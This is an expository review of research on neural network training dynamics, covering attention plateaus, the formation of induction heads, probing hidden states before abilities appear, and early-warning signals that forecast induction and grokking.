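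Longer inputs make attention harder to learn, as the 1-in-20 example suggests. *Emergent Capabilities* includes an artificial task where each cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased attention towards the right cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps for any row length. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that longer contexts also delay *induction heads*, the best-studied attention circuit. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider predict when these heads form from the batch size and context size, whatever the size of the model.

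### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Given A B C A B, it predicts C. This takes two heads in different layers. A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer adds information to each token about the one before it, so C is marked as following B. At the second B, the induction head attends to the token marked as following B, which is C, and copies it to the output. The induction head can't find C without the information from the previous-token head.

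In 2022, Olsson and colleagues reported in Transformer Circuits Thread that induction heads form during a short phase in which language models also gain most of their ability to learn from context. They tested the link by changing the models so that each attention key included information about the previous token. As Barez and colleagues describe, this change let one-layer models learn from context, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models went through the transition earlier.

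According to two theories of how the circuit forms, the previous-token head does not form first and serve as an early warning, even though the induction head can't work without it.

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences made from two or three distinct symbols. Each sequence had its own random table of the probabilities that one symbol would follow another. The best strategy is to find earlier copies of the current symbol and count what came next. During the plateau, the networks instead based their predictions on how often each symbol had appeared in the sequence so far.

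In an analysis of a simplified version of the network with all weights starting at zero, the first gradient step changes only the second layer, which begins to match each symbol with itself. The first layer's gradient is exactly zero until this has happened. The first layer starts to attend to the previous token only on the second step, and it needs a much larger step to do so. The theory therefore predicts that the matching part develops first and the previous-token part last, but not how much time separates them.

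In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024), a network sees eight items, each followed by a label, and then has to label a new item of the same class as one of the eight. There are 32 possible labels. The networks first learned to guess one of the eight labels in the context, which raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8, and later jumped to near-perfect accuracy. In all six runs, attention to the previous token and attention to the correct label both appeared right at the jump.

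Reddy explains the jump with a model that has three strengths: b for attention to the previous token, a for matching, and c for the final classifier. With N pairs in the context and M possible labels, the loss is

ln(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (M − N)e^(−z′))

where

z = c(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N)

z′ = ce^y/(e^y + 2N)

y = ae^b/(e^b + N)

(Reddy uses Greek letters for the strengths and L for M.) When all three strengths are zero, only c has a nonzero gradient, so the part nearest the output moves first. The gradient for a is proportional to c, and the gradient for b is proportional to both a and c. The table shows gradient flow on this loss for N = 8 and M = 32.

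| Time | Classifier strength c | Attention to previous token | Attention to correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11% | 6% | 3.47 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 12% | 6% | 3.36 |
| 80 | 3.6 | 16% | 7% | 3.27 |
| 90 | 4.2 | 25% | 8% | 3.18 |
| 95 | 4.6 | 43% | 14% | 2.91 |
| 97.5 | 5.1 | 71% | 38% | 1.73 |

Attention to the previous token passes 50% at about time 96, and the loss halves at time 97.5, a fractional lead of less than 0.02. By about time 58, the classifier is already half as strong as it is at time 97.5, a fractional lead of 0.41. But the classifier's progress also shows in the output, since the classifier is what lets the network guess from the labels in the context.

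The guessing phase seems to help the circuit form. When Reddy removed it from a minimal version of the network by putting every possible label in each context, only two of six runs learned the task. In experiments by Edelman and colleagues, the early strategy slowed learning. Networks learned faster when trained on sequences where the overall frequencies of symbols were useless, even when they were tested on the original kind of sequence. Whether a partial solution helps may depend on whether the full solution can reuse what the network has learned, as it can with Reddy's classifier.

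### Fixing one part of the circuit in place

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, looked for the cause of the plateau using a method they call *clamping*. They supplied parts of the circuit from the start of training and let the network learn the rest. Their two-layer transformers saw two handwritten characters, each with one of five labels, then had to label a third character that matched one of the first two. During the plateau, the networks chose between the two labels in the context and were right half the time.

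Giving the network only the attention to the previous token barely changed the shape of the loss curve. Giving it everything the first layer does, including copying the previous token forward, shortened the sudden improvement from about 200,000 training steps to 75,000. When the network had to learn only how to copy the label to the output, the loss fell smoothly with no plateau. It fell almost as smoothly when the network had to learn only the matching. Singh and colleagues conclude that the previous-token step, the matching and the copying interact. Earlier work had mostly overlooked the copying.

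They illustrate this with a toy model whose output is the product of three quantities. If each is a single number that starts at 0.01 and should end at 1, this is the three-layer linear chain from earlier. Setting one of the numbers to 1 from the start cuts the wait from 99 to 4.6, and setting two cuts it to 0.7. The parts therefore take much longer to learn together than separately. All three numbers grow at the same time in this model, so it explains the delay but doesn't predict that any part is learned before the others.

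Clamping also showed why some data delay the circuit's formation. More classes of character slowed only the matching, and more labels slowed only the copying. These experiments measure how fast each part can form when the others are finished, not when it forms in an ordinary run. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) raises the related concern that freezing some weights to force learning into stages, as some theories do, can hide what happens when values and attention change together.

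### When linear attention learns in steps

Whether attention learns in one jump or several can depend on how the network stores its queries and keys. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, solved much of the theory for a layer of linear attention. Each sequence contains examples of a new linear rule, and the network has to apply the rule to a final input. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the variances of the inputs along their main directions, from largest to smallest. (They write λ for s.)

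Many theoretical papers merge each head's query and key weights into one matrix. Zhang and colleagues showed that the network is then equivalent to a two-layer linear network whose inputs are products of the original ones. It has one plateau and one drop, and the plateau lasts about

τ ln(1/ε) / √(s₁⁴ + s₂⁴ + …)

Real transformers keep the query and key weights separate, so the signal passes through three small weights. In the simplest case, where each head has one query direction and one key direction, the loss falls in steps. As in the simulation by Kunin and colleagues, the heads learn the input directions in order of variance, largest first, and the loss drops once for each direction. For variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and 31 examples per sequence, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives plateaus at losses of 1.00, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21, and a final loss of 0.14. Their simulations closely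 matched the predicted levels.

While a head is weak, the size v of its weights follows

τ dv/dt = s²v²

so a head that starts at size ε waits about τ/(s²ε). From the same starting size, the direction with variance 0.1 takes 16 times as long as the one with variance 0.4.

The loss has fewer plateaus when each attention head has more query-key pairs. With eight input directions, it had eight clear plateaus with one pair per head, four with two, and two with four. All the pairs in a head share one value weight. Once the first pair has made that weight large, the others get a much stronger gradient and are learned soon after.

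The two versions also imply different internal changes before the output changes. If all the variances are equal, the merged version should show silent alignment, because it is a two-layer linear network. If they are unequal, its query-key matrix first turns toward the wrong direction, as happens with correlated inputs. For the four variances above and very long sequences, this early direction is about 64° from the final one.

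For separate weights, Zhang and colleagues report that a head's queries and keys grow and align with a new direction during each drop. Their equation assumes that alignment is already complete, so it predicts that the weights grow only slightly before the output changes. With s = 1 and ε = 0.01, the weights reach half their final size earlier than the output does by only about 1% of the wait. The earlier result for three small weights in a row suggests that some of the alignment should happen on the plateau, but their equation can't show this because it starts from aligned weights.

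Some of this carries over to ordinary attention. When Zhang and colleagues restored the softmax, the loss still dropped once in the merged version and several times in the separate version. Larger initial weights shortened the plateaus in both linear versions, and at the largest scale the loss fell smoothly from the start. The stepwise loss curve also depends on the optimiser. Dragutinović and colleagues found that linear attention learns all its heads at the same time when trained with simplified Muon.

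## Do hidden states hold the answer before the output does?

Hidden states sometimes hold the answer before the output does. In the clearest case, small image generators could combine colour and size in a new way about 2,000 training steps before an ordinary prompt produced the combination. Researchers showed this by changing the networks' internal states, which is stronger evidence than a probe provides. Probes often find the right answer in the hidden states of a network whose output is wrong, but many of those results have more mundane explanations.

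### Effective rank before a skill appears

Billa ran the broadest study, training six transformers with between 405,000 and 151 million parameters. Each learned eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting digits, comparing numbers, parity, addition, remainders and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, making 144 combinations of task, level and network. Billa counted a combination as learned from the first checkpoint at which at least half the answers were exactly right, provided accuracy stayed that high for three checkpoints in a row. By this definition, the networks learned 142 of the 144, between steps 100 and 56,000.

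The internal measure was *effective rank*, which is roughly the number of dimensions over which the hidden states spread. For each task, Billa collected the final-layer hidden states for 200 examples in a matrix and computed its singular values. If p₁, p₂, … are the singular values divided by their total, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. If one has a share of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the effective rank is about 1.4.

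For every task in every network, the effective rank collapsed within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. Its lowest value depended on the task. For remainders it was about 2 at every network size, which fits the two-dimensional circles that networks use for modular addition. The collapse was deepest near the output. In the 25-million-parameter network, the effective rank for remainders at the low point was 14.8 in the first layer and 2.3 in the last.

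The networks learned the middle level of the hard tasks (addition, remainders and multiplication) between steps 2,600 and 6,900, long after the collapse. The collapse also came first in all 54 cases when Billa repeated the runs with different random seeds. Across all three levels of difficulty, it came first in only 89% of cases in two of the larger networks, probably because they learned the simplest versions so early. (The network with 85 million parameters could multiply single digits by step 500.) The larger networks also showed no lead on the easy tasks.

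### What the probes found

At each checkpoint, Billa also trained a linear probe for each task to predict the next token of the correct answer from the final-layer hidden states. The table shows results for the smallest network on each task at the middle difficulty level, taken from the last checkpoint before the network learned the task. The network's score is the share of answers it got exactly right, while the probe's score is the share of individual tokens it predicted correctly.

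These scores are not comparable, because one wrong token makes a whole answer wrong. The last column, calculated from the exact-answer scores, gives the highest share of single tokens the network itself could have got right, assuming evenly drawn numbers and answers made only of digits or letters.

| Task | Network, exact answers | Probe, single tokens | Network's best possible score on single tokens |
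|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Reversing | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Comparing | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Parity | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Sorting | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Addition | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Remainders | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Multiplication | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

On addition, the network may have got as many single digits right as the probe did, even though the probe scored 0.75 and the network 0.43. The probe clearly beats the highest score the output could have achieved only on sorting and remainders. (If the scored tokens included an end marker, which is easy to predict, that limit would rise to about 0.74 for remainders.) On copying, the network could have scored anywhere from 0 to 0.80 on single digits, so its hidden states may well have contained more than its output did, but these figures can't settle whether they did.

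The comparison is misleading for the parity task, where the networks spell their answers letter by letter, as ODD or EVEN. A probe that guesses the first letter at random and then completes the word gets six letters out of seven right, or 0.86. A score of 0.87 is therefore no evidence that the hidden states contain the parity. The comparison task has the same problem, and its probes scored well even on networks with random weights. Billa attributes this to the probe, which can itself learn to map structured inputs to a few possible outputs.

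Parity and comparison are also awkward examples of easy tasks. Always answering "odd" is right about half the time, so a network that has learned nothing about parity is already close to the 50% threshold. On some of the early dates, the network may have crossed that threshold by chance.

Even where the probe does better than the network's output, the gap may mean less than it seems to. The network's own last step is also a linear classifier on the final hidden states, so the probe in effect replaces that step with one fitted to a single task. The table also doesn't show that the hidden states hold the answer well before the output does, because it covers a checkpoint at most 100 steps before the network learned the task. A network that gets 43% of its sums right has already learned much of the task.

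### Why the collapse is a poor predictor

The collapse comes so early that almost anything the network learns slowly will come after it. In the smallest network, accuracy on remainders passed 50% at step 3,200 for the easiest level, 6,500 for the middle one and 16,000 for the hardest. The collapse was over by about step 1,000 in each case, so it preceded the output change by anywhere from about 2,000 to 15,000 steps, and nearly all of that variation comes from when the output changed. The end of memorisation in grokking has the same drawback, since it came at about the same epoch however long the network then took to generalise.

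Billa tested whether the effective rank at the low point predicts the order in which a network learns its tasks. It predicted the order correctly about 93% of the time when one task was hard and the other easy, but did no better than chance when both tasks came from the same group. Other measures were not much more useful. In the smallest network, the curvature of the loss also changed before the network learned each hard task, but it varied so much between checkpoints that Billa considered it unreliable for monitoring. The local learning coefficient, an estimate of the loss landscape's complexity, showed no distinct change.

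The most impressive-sounding result comes from Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Billa looked for a task that this model learns late and found logical deduction, which requires working out an order from several clues. Accuracy was 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. The effective rank reached its low point at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000, which Billa reports as a lead of about 49,000 steps. Billa must be dating the output change to around step 50,000, when the model still got three quarters of the questions wrong.

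The lead is long mainly because the collapse happens at the beginning of training. Seven easier benchmarks also reached their low points by step 256. A smaller Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, had the same collapse and recovery on the deduction task, but its accuracy peaked at 28% and later fell to 4%. Treating the collapse as a sign of coming ability would have produced a false alarm for that model.

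No intervention has shown that the collapse helps networks learn. Billa froze one layer of the smallest network for the first 1,000 steps to see whether this would delay learning of the hard tasks. With one random seed, freezing the output layer delayed three-digit addition by 14,000 steps, while freezing the input layer sped it up by 8,000. With another seed, both delayed it. Billa concludes that the experiment gives no reliable causal evidence.

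### Jumps created by the metric

A gap between probe and output can also come from how the output is scored. Suppose a network copies five digits, and the share of digits it gets right rises linearly from 0 to 1 over 1,000 steps. It gets half the digits right at step 500. If errors are independent, the share of answers with all five digits right is the fifth power of the share of digits right, so it is 3% at step 500 and doesn't reach 50% until step 871. Someone who scored a probe by digit and the output by whole answer would find a fractional lead of 0.43, even if the probe never got more digits right than the output did.

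*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues, in Billa's summary, that an ability can seem to emerge suddenly just because of the metric used to measure it. In Billa's own networks, for example, log-probability rose well before accuracy did. When log-probability was halfway to its final value, accuracy was typically still between 0 and 15%.

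Grokking can look more abrupt than it is for the same reason. Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai found grokking in linear models. Suppose such a model's errors on new examples are normally distributed with standard deviation e^(−t) at time t, and an answer counts as correct if its error is smaller than 0.01. Accuracy is then 6% at time 2, 41% at time 4 and 86% at time 5, although the errors shrink at the same exponential rate throughout.

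Accuracy can still be the right measure of the output, but the time between a probe finding the answer and the output giving it can count as evidence of hidden knowledge only if both are scored by the same rule.

### Following a probe through training

Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, used much stricter controls and found a much smaller effect. The study used a 30-million-parameter transformer that applies the same four layers repeatedly. It had to follow chains of relations, such as "the teacher of the neighbour of X", to one of 40 possible answers. One version was trained on questions in English-like sentences and another on the same kind of question in arbitrary symbols.

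Lam-Muir trained probes on the hidden state just before the answer, using only questions the network had not yet answered correctly. For the English-like version, the probe picked the right answer 5.6% of the time. Chance is 2.5%, and a probe on an untrained network also scored 2.5%. But a baseline that used only answer frequency scored 4.8%, so the hidden states added less than one percentage point. For the symbolic version, the probe scored 10.2%, compared with 4.6% for both the untrained network and the frequency baseline. This suggests some information about the answer is present early, though far too little to count as a hidden solution. Lam-Muir did not intervene on the hidden states.

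Lam-Muir found that comparing probe scores across successive checkpoints would not reliably show whether the hidden states were gaining information. The test excludes questions the network already answers correctly, so the set of questions changes as the network learns. Suppose the probe scores 10% on easier questions and 2% on an equal number of harder ones, for an average of 6%. If the network then learns all the easier questions and the probe's score on the harder ones doubles to 4%, the average falls from 6% to 4% even though the hidden states contain more information. In Lam-Muir's data, only about 55% of the eligible questions were still eligible at the next checkpoint, and none stayed eligible throughout.

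The learning curves in the same study look like hidden progress. The English-like version took 13,055 epochs to master chains of three relations, and during that time it never got more than 3 of 40 four-relation questions right. It then mastered four-relation chains in 8 epochs. The model may have spent the earlier training developing internal mechanisms that it could reuse for longer chains, but Lam-Muir points out that the accuracy curves can't show this.

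In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) probed a model throughout training and found no sign that its hidden states held the answer before its output did. The model, a 350-million-parameter transformer, learned to write short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Given five pairs of grids, it had to write a program that turned the first grid in each pair into the second. The training text never included the intermediate grids between instructions. About every 5% of training, they trained probes to read the robot's current position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle.

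For the first half of training, about 10% of the programs were correct. The share rose to 25% by the three-quarter mark and to 92% by the end. The probe scores rose steadily over that last quarter, along with the share of correct programs. Over the second half of training, a linear fit between the two accounted for 82 to 90% of the variation, depending on the type of probe.

The probes also scored well early in training. About a fifth of the way through, however, the network was writing the same program for every problem, so the probe had almost nothing to work out, and its high score isn't good evidence that the hidden states were ahead of the output. As a control, Jin and Rinard swapped the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right", recalculated where the robot would have gone, and trained a new probe to predict the robot's new states from the same hidden states. If the hidden states recorded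 only the instructions, and the probe learned what they meant, both sets of meanings should be equally easy to learn. Early in training they were. By the end, a linear probe scored 63% with the true meanings, 57% with left and right swapped, and 53% when every instruction had a new meaning. So the trained network's hidden states did contain some information about the robot's actual state. The control changed only what the probe had to predict, so it doesn't show that the network used this information.

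*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) reports a similar result from probing two networks at successive training checkpoints. One network never developed a clear linear representation of the maze. In the other, the representation improved most when performance improved most. The paper calls this "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the network uses the representation.

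*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a game-playing agent whose planning concepts became readable to a probe early in training, mostly within the first fifth. These concepts describe what the agent will do later, so the correct answers for the probe change as the agent improves. As with Lam-Muir's questions, a rise in probe accuracy would reflect both better representations and the change in correct answers.

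### Board states that networks use

Interventions give much better evidence that a network uses what a probe finds, and the best-known examples come from the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer trained only on lists of moves. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) shows that linear probes can read the board from the hidden states if they label each piece as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. Editing the hidden states to change a piece changed which moves the network predicted as legal.

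In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) extended this to networks trained on two versions of the game with different rules. To change a piece, they added the probe's direction for the new state to the activations in all eight layers. Directions taken from one version of the game worked nearly as well on boards from the other. The network evidently used a shared representation of the board, which would be hard to conclude from probe accuracy alone.

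These edits show that the board representation is usable, but because they were all made on fully trained networks, they don't show whether it existed before the network could play legally. Repeating the probes and edits at successive training checkpoints would be a good test, since the true board is always known and the network's predictions are easy to check.

A checkers study gives weak evidence that a network can represent the board without playing well. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained transformers to predict games one character at a time. One trained on random games rarely wrote a valid game, while one trained on human games mostly did, yet probes read the board from their hidden states about equally well. But a single wrong character made a whole game invalid. A network that got 99% of characters right, with independent errors, would complete a 400-character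 game correctly less than 2% of the time. The network trained on random games may therefore have been much better at checkers than its score suggests. Joshi and colleagues also did not test whether it used the board representation.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) combined checkpoints with interventions. They trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to draw circles of a requested colour and size. The training images included large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. The researchers then tested when the models could draw a small blue circle, using a separate classifier to judge the results.

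At first the models drew something close to one of the combinations they had seen, such as a small red circle. Then the outputs shifted fairly suddenly towards the right combination. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. Park and colleagues then went back to earlier checkpoints and strengthened the component for "blue" in the model's internal representation of the prompt, which let all five runs draw small blue circles from about step 6,000. For the runs that eventually succeeded with ordinary prompts, the lead was about 2,000 steps, a fractional lead of about 0.25.

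This lead is more convincing than those from probes. The classifier scored both kinds of output by the same rule, so the metric didn't create the gap. The intervention didn't work before about step 6,000, so it wasn't supplying the whole ability. In another test, Park and colleagues inserted the part of the finished model that processes the prompt into earlier checkpoints. These models started to draw the right image at about the same step as with the intervention. They conclude that the models could already combine the concepts by then, and that the rest of training mainly connected ordinary prompts to that ability.

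However, an observer could also have detected the ability without access to the model's internals. Prompts for an exaggerated blue, with colour values of (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) instead of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), worked from about the same step as the internal change. The internal change therefore came before the output change only for the original kind of prompt. To use more extreme prompts, an observer would still have to know which concept to exaggerate.

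Specially designed inputs can also reveal other stages of learning. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) edited photographs so that each pixel's values followed the distribution for a different class. Between about steps 16 and 4,096, image classifiers tended to assign the edited photographs to that other class, most often around step 512, but they later stopped. This test shows, without a probe, what the networks relied on at each stage.

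Ordinary prompts may also fail to elicit an ability that an intervention reveals. Park and colleagues trained a model on photographs of celebrities that included no women wearing hats. Interventions began to produce images of women wearing hats at around step 500,000, but ordinary prompts still had not done so by step 2 million. For a forecaster, this is another false alarm, because the model did change internally but the expected output did not follow.

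Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, offer a theory of the sudden turn. In their simplified task, each concept has its own direction, and a network has to reproduce its input. Each training example contains one concept, and the test input combines them. The network has two linear layers that share weights U, so its output for an input x is Wx, where W = UUᵀ. In a perfect network, the diagonal entries of W for the concepts are 1, and the entries that link different concepts are 0.

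Let two concepts have strengths s₁ > s₂, which depend on how distinct and varied their examples are. (Yang and colleagues write a for these strengths.) While the weights are small, their equations give these growth rates:

correct entry for the weak concept: 2s₂

incorrect entry linking the two concepts: s₁ + s₂

The incorrect entry grows faster than the correct one at first. If it starts out positive, it pushes the output for the weak concept in the right direction on the test input, and the test loss falls. Once the network has learned the strong concept, the incorrect entry shrinks at a rate of (s₁ − s₂)/2, and the output turns back towards the training examples. The correct entry does not grow large enough to bring the output to the right combination until later. With strengths of 4 and 1, the incorrect entry first grows at a rate of 5, compared with 2 for the correct one, and then shrinks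 at a rate of 1.5.

In this model, the output can therefore start to improve before the right internal structure has formed. Yang and colleagues call this early improvement an "illusion of generalizing". In diffusion models that drew coloured circles, they saw the predicted bend and a test loss that fell, rose and fell again. They did not intervene on the hidden states.

The theory explains the order in which the concepts appear and the turn in the outputs, but not the 2,000 steps during which only interventions or exaggerated prompts worked. The matrix W fully describes how the network responds to its inputs, so anyone could measure every entry from the outputs alone. The model also has no separate stage for turning a prompt into an internal representation, and Park and colleagues locate the delay in that stage.

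## Can internal changes forecast when a behaviour will appear?

Internal changes have forecast at least one behaviour. In small transformers trained on artificial languages, the growth of one attention circuit predicts when the network will learn to exploit repeated passages, with a lead time of about 15% of the training run. For grokking, most of the proposed warning signs appear before test accuracy rises, but many are poor guides to when it will rise, and some also appear in networks that never generalise.

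An internal change that comes before a behaviour is not enough to forecast it. The observer has to fix the rule for raising an alarm before seeing the run, and then predict when the behaviour will appear, with a margin of error. The observer also has to test the rule on runs in which the behaviour never appears. Without such runs, an alarm that goes off early in every run, as the collapse in effective rank did in Billa's networks, would look perfect.

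Howe distinguishes several reasons why a behaviour might not appear. The run may have been too short, in which case an alarm may have been right. The network may have learned the wrong structure. Or the experimenter may have made the behaviour impossible, for instance by removing the data it depends on. These *blocked runs* are the cleanest way to count false alarms. Howe also scores every rule on how well its alarm times rank the runs and on how early the alarms come, because a rule that only detects the behaviour as it arrives can still rank the runs perfectly.

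### Forecasting induction run by run

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings but different random seeds. The training language had fixed probabilities for which token follows which, plus passages that repeated at varying distances. A network counted as having learned induction once its copy advantage reached 2 nats at two evaluations in a row, which means it gave the right token about seven times the probability when the passage had appeared before. The networks met this criterion between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

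The circuit alarm went off when a first-layer head's score for attending to the previous token reached 0.10. An induction head needs this earlier head to find what followed the current token last time. In these runs, which were mentioned earlier, the circuit alarm had a median lead of 975 steps, compared with 50 for a threshold on the training loss. The circuit's alarm times had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the times at which induction appeared. The loss threshold, which Howe chose with hindsight to make it perform as well as possible, ranked the runs equally well but went off 25 steps late in one run. The networks' weak early copying was almost uncorrelated with the timing (−0.03).

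Howe set an error interval by measuring how much the lead varied in the first 15 runs, and forecast that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. For an alarm at step 5,400, for instance, the forecast is between steps 6,225 and 6,525. Induction appeared within the forecast interval in all 15 of the remaining runs. The alarm therefore narrows the range to 300 steps, about a sixth of the full spread of 1,750.

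Howe then froze the rule and tried it on new networks:

| Test | Forecasts that contained the right time | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wider network, fewer repetitions | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New language of the same type | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

Three blocked runs are weak evidence, because a rule that gave false alarms in a third of such runs would still give none in three runs 30% of the time. The original experiment had 15 more blocked runs, and none set off the alarm. Ten of those networks trained on the language without any repetition, and five had only one layer, which is too few for induction. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition, but its score never got above 0.061.

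This lead seems to contradict Reddy's theory of the induction circuit, in which attention to the previous token passes 50% almost exactly when the loss falls. The difference in threshold probably explains much of the discrepancy. In Reddy's model, that attention rises from 11% to 16% by time 80 and the loss halves at time 97.5, so this small rise has a fractional lead of 0.18. Howe's threshold of 0.10 also detects a small early rise.

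Public language models show the same order, sometimes with a much larger early rise in the previous-token score. In the Pythia models, this score reached 0.37 after 1.07 billion training tokens, while the copy advantage was still about 0.02 nats. By the next checkpoint Howe tested, the copy advantage was 9.7 nats. The order also held in two generations of OLMo models. But all five sets of Pythia models learned induction by the same checkpoint, so there were no differences in timing for an alarm to predict.

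*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) describes a more general signal, calculated from the spectrum of each attention head, in three models with about a billion parameters. For each plotted head, the signal had risen by the checkpoint where the head took on its role. These were the most specialised heads of each type, so the result doesn't show how often the signal rises in heads that never specialise. The heads that made up the induction circuit also changed a good deal during training, so tracking a single head could be misleading.

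### A language that fools the alarm

Next, Howe built a language to break the rule. The probabilities for the next token depended partly on the token before the current one, so attending to the previous token improved predictions even when the text contained no repetition. The alarm went off in all 10 blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. The previous-token head had formed as usual, but it served a different purpose.

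The fix was to require two signals at the same evaluation, the previous-token score and an early rise in copying. Neither was reliable alone, since the copying signal also gave brief false alarms in two of ten runs. Together they gave no false alarms in either kind of language, and in 10 runs of the new language they perfectly predicted the order in which the runs developed induction, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe reports no false alarms in a total of 33 blocked runs when the appropriate rule was used, though the true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

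The combined rule is only partly internal, because copying is an output behaviour. This seems to me a reasonable trade-off, but an observer has to know which behaviour to look for as well as which circuit.

### The alarm comes at a fixed fraction of the wait

The forecast of 975 steps is unreliable when training speeds up or slows down. Halving the batch size lengthened the lead by a factor of 2.35, about as much as halving the learning rate did. The alarm's timing was much more stable as a fraction of the time to induction. Across Howe's 80 runs, that fraction ranged only from 0.74 to 0.90, around the median of 0.843.

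Having noticed this only after the fact, Howe froze a new rule and tested it at a learning rate that no earlier run had used. The rule predicted that induction would appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm time. It did in all 5 runs, with ratios between 1.16 and 1.23.

The new rule is much less precise, however. For an alarm at step 5,400, it gives an interval of 1,350 steps, which is most of the spread among the original 30 runs. The old rule gave 300. Five successes out of five are also weak evidence, since a rule that was right only 55% of the time would have the same result in one of every 20 such tests.

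It is unknown why the fraction is about 0.84. Howe guesses that the parts of the task compete for the gradient. Howe's tests varied the network's width, the batch size, the learning rate and the data. A constant fraction across learning rates is expected, because under gradient flow the learning rate only rescales time. Varying the initialisation scale ε would be a better test, because a constant fraction would then point towards growth with κ > 2.

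The larger limitation is that all this concerns one ability in small networks, and researchers already knew which circuit it depends on. For most abilities, nobody knows the circuit. A company training a large model also has only one run, with no blocked runs to compare it with. Howe suggests making blocked runs by removing the relevant training data, which seems feasible for a narrow ability but much harder for something like general planning.

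### Warnings of grokking

Howe's attempts to forecast grokking went less well. They used 466 runs on modular arithmetic or handwritten digits, including many in which Howe had deliberately changed the timing of grokking by up to a factor of 100. On ordinary digit runs, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay, with no false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure.

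The forecaster's performance collapsed when Howe tested it on the runs with altered timing. It had learned to withhold alarms based on context such as the weight norm, which the interventions changed. A simpler probe of what the network represented still gave advance warning, but it was more prone to false alarms. The best compromise raised the alarm only when the weight norm was also in a range that earlier work had linked to generalisation. It gave 12,400 steps of warning on the altered runs and missed none of them.

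On arithmetic tasks, every forecaster had a false alarm rate above 5%. Some networks that never generalised had internal structure that looked complete, and they showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before grokking. Swaroop's networks with wrong training labels had the same problem. A spectral probe, which needed no labels, at first gave 34,200 steps of warning. In fresh runs it gave false alarms, and it turned out to be detecting mostly Howe's interventions.

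A signal can easily appear before grokking, because memorisation does too. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) compares memorisation with a signal based on synchronisation inside the network. Memorisation came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, and in every task it came earlier on average than the synchronisation signal. In eight of nine tasks, the time between the signal and grokking varied more than the time of grokking itself, so adding a typical gap to the signal's time would have predicted grokking less accurately than guessing the average grokking time.

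A measure of how well a network separates its classes does better on this test. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, took the hidden states for held-out examples and divided the average squared distance between classes by the average squared distance within them. The alarm went off when this ratio reached 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, it came between 500 and 1,300 steps before test accuracy passed 95%, with an average of 950. If we add 950 steps to each alarm, the typical error is about 250 steps, compared with 470 for guessing the average grokking time. (Both figures use averages from the same eight runs, so they are somewhat flattering.)

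But all eight of those runs grokked, so they can't be used to estimate how often the alarm would be false. The lead time also depends heavily on the task. In single runs, it was 400 steps for addition, 2,900 for division and 14,800 for combining reorderings of five objects. Someone who didn't know how long a new task usually takes could not use the alarm to predict when the network would grok.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, proposes a signal based on the order of training steps. Take two small batches, A and B, and update the network on A then B. Then go back and update it on B then A. If θ_AB and θ_BA are the resulting weights, g_A and g_B the gradients and η the step size, the signal is

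‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ ‖ηg_B‖)

Xu's warning signal is zero if the order of two training updates makes no difference, and it grows with the curvature of the loss. It counts as a warning when it exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value. Xu tested it on translating simple commands into actions and on tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In the runs that grokked, every warning came before the grokking, with fractional leads between 0.17 and 0.98.

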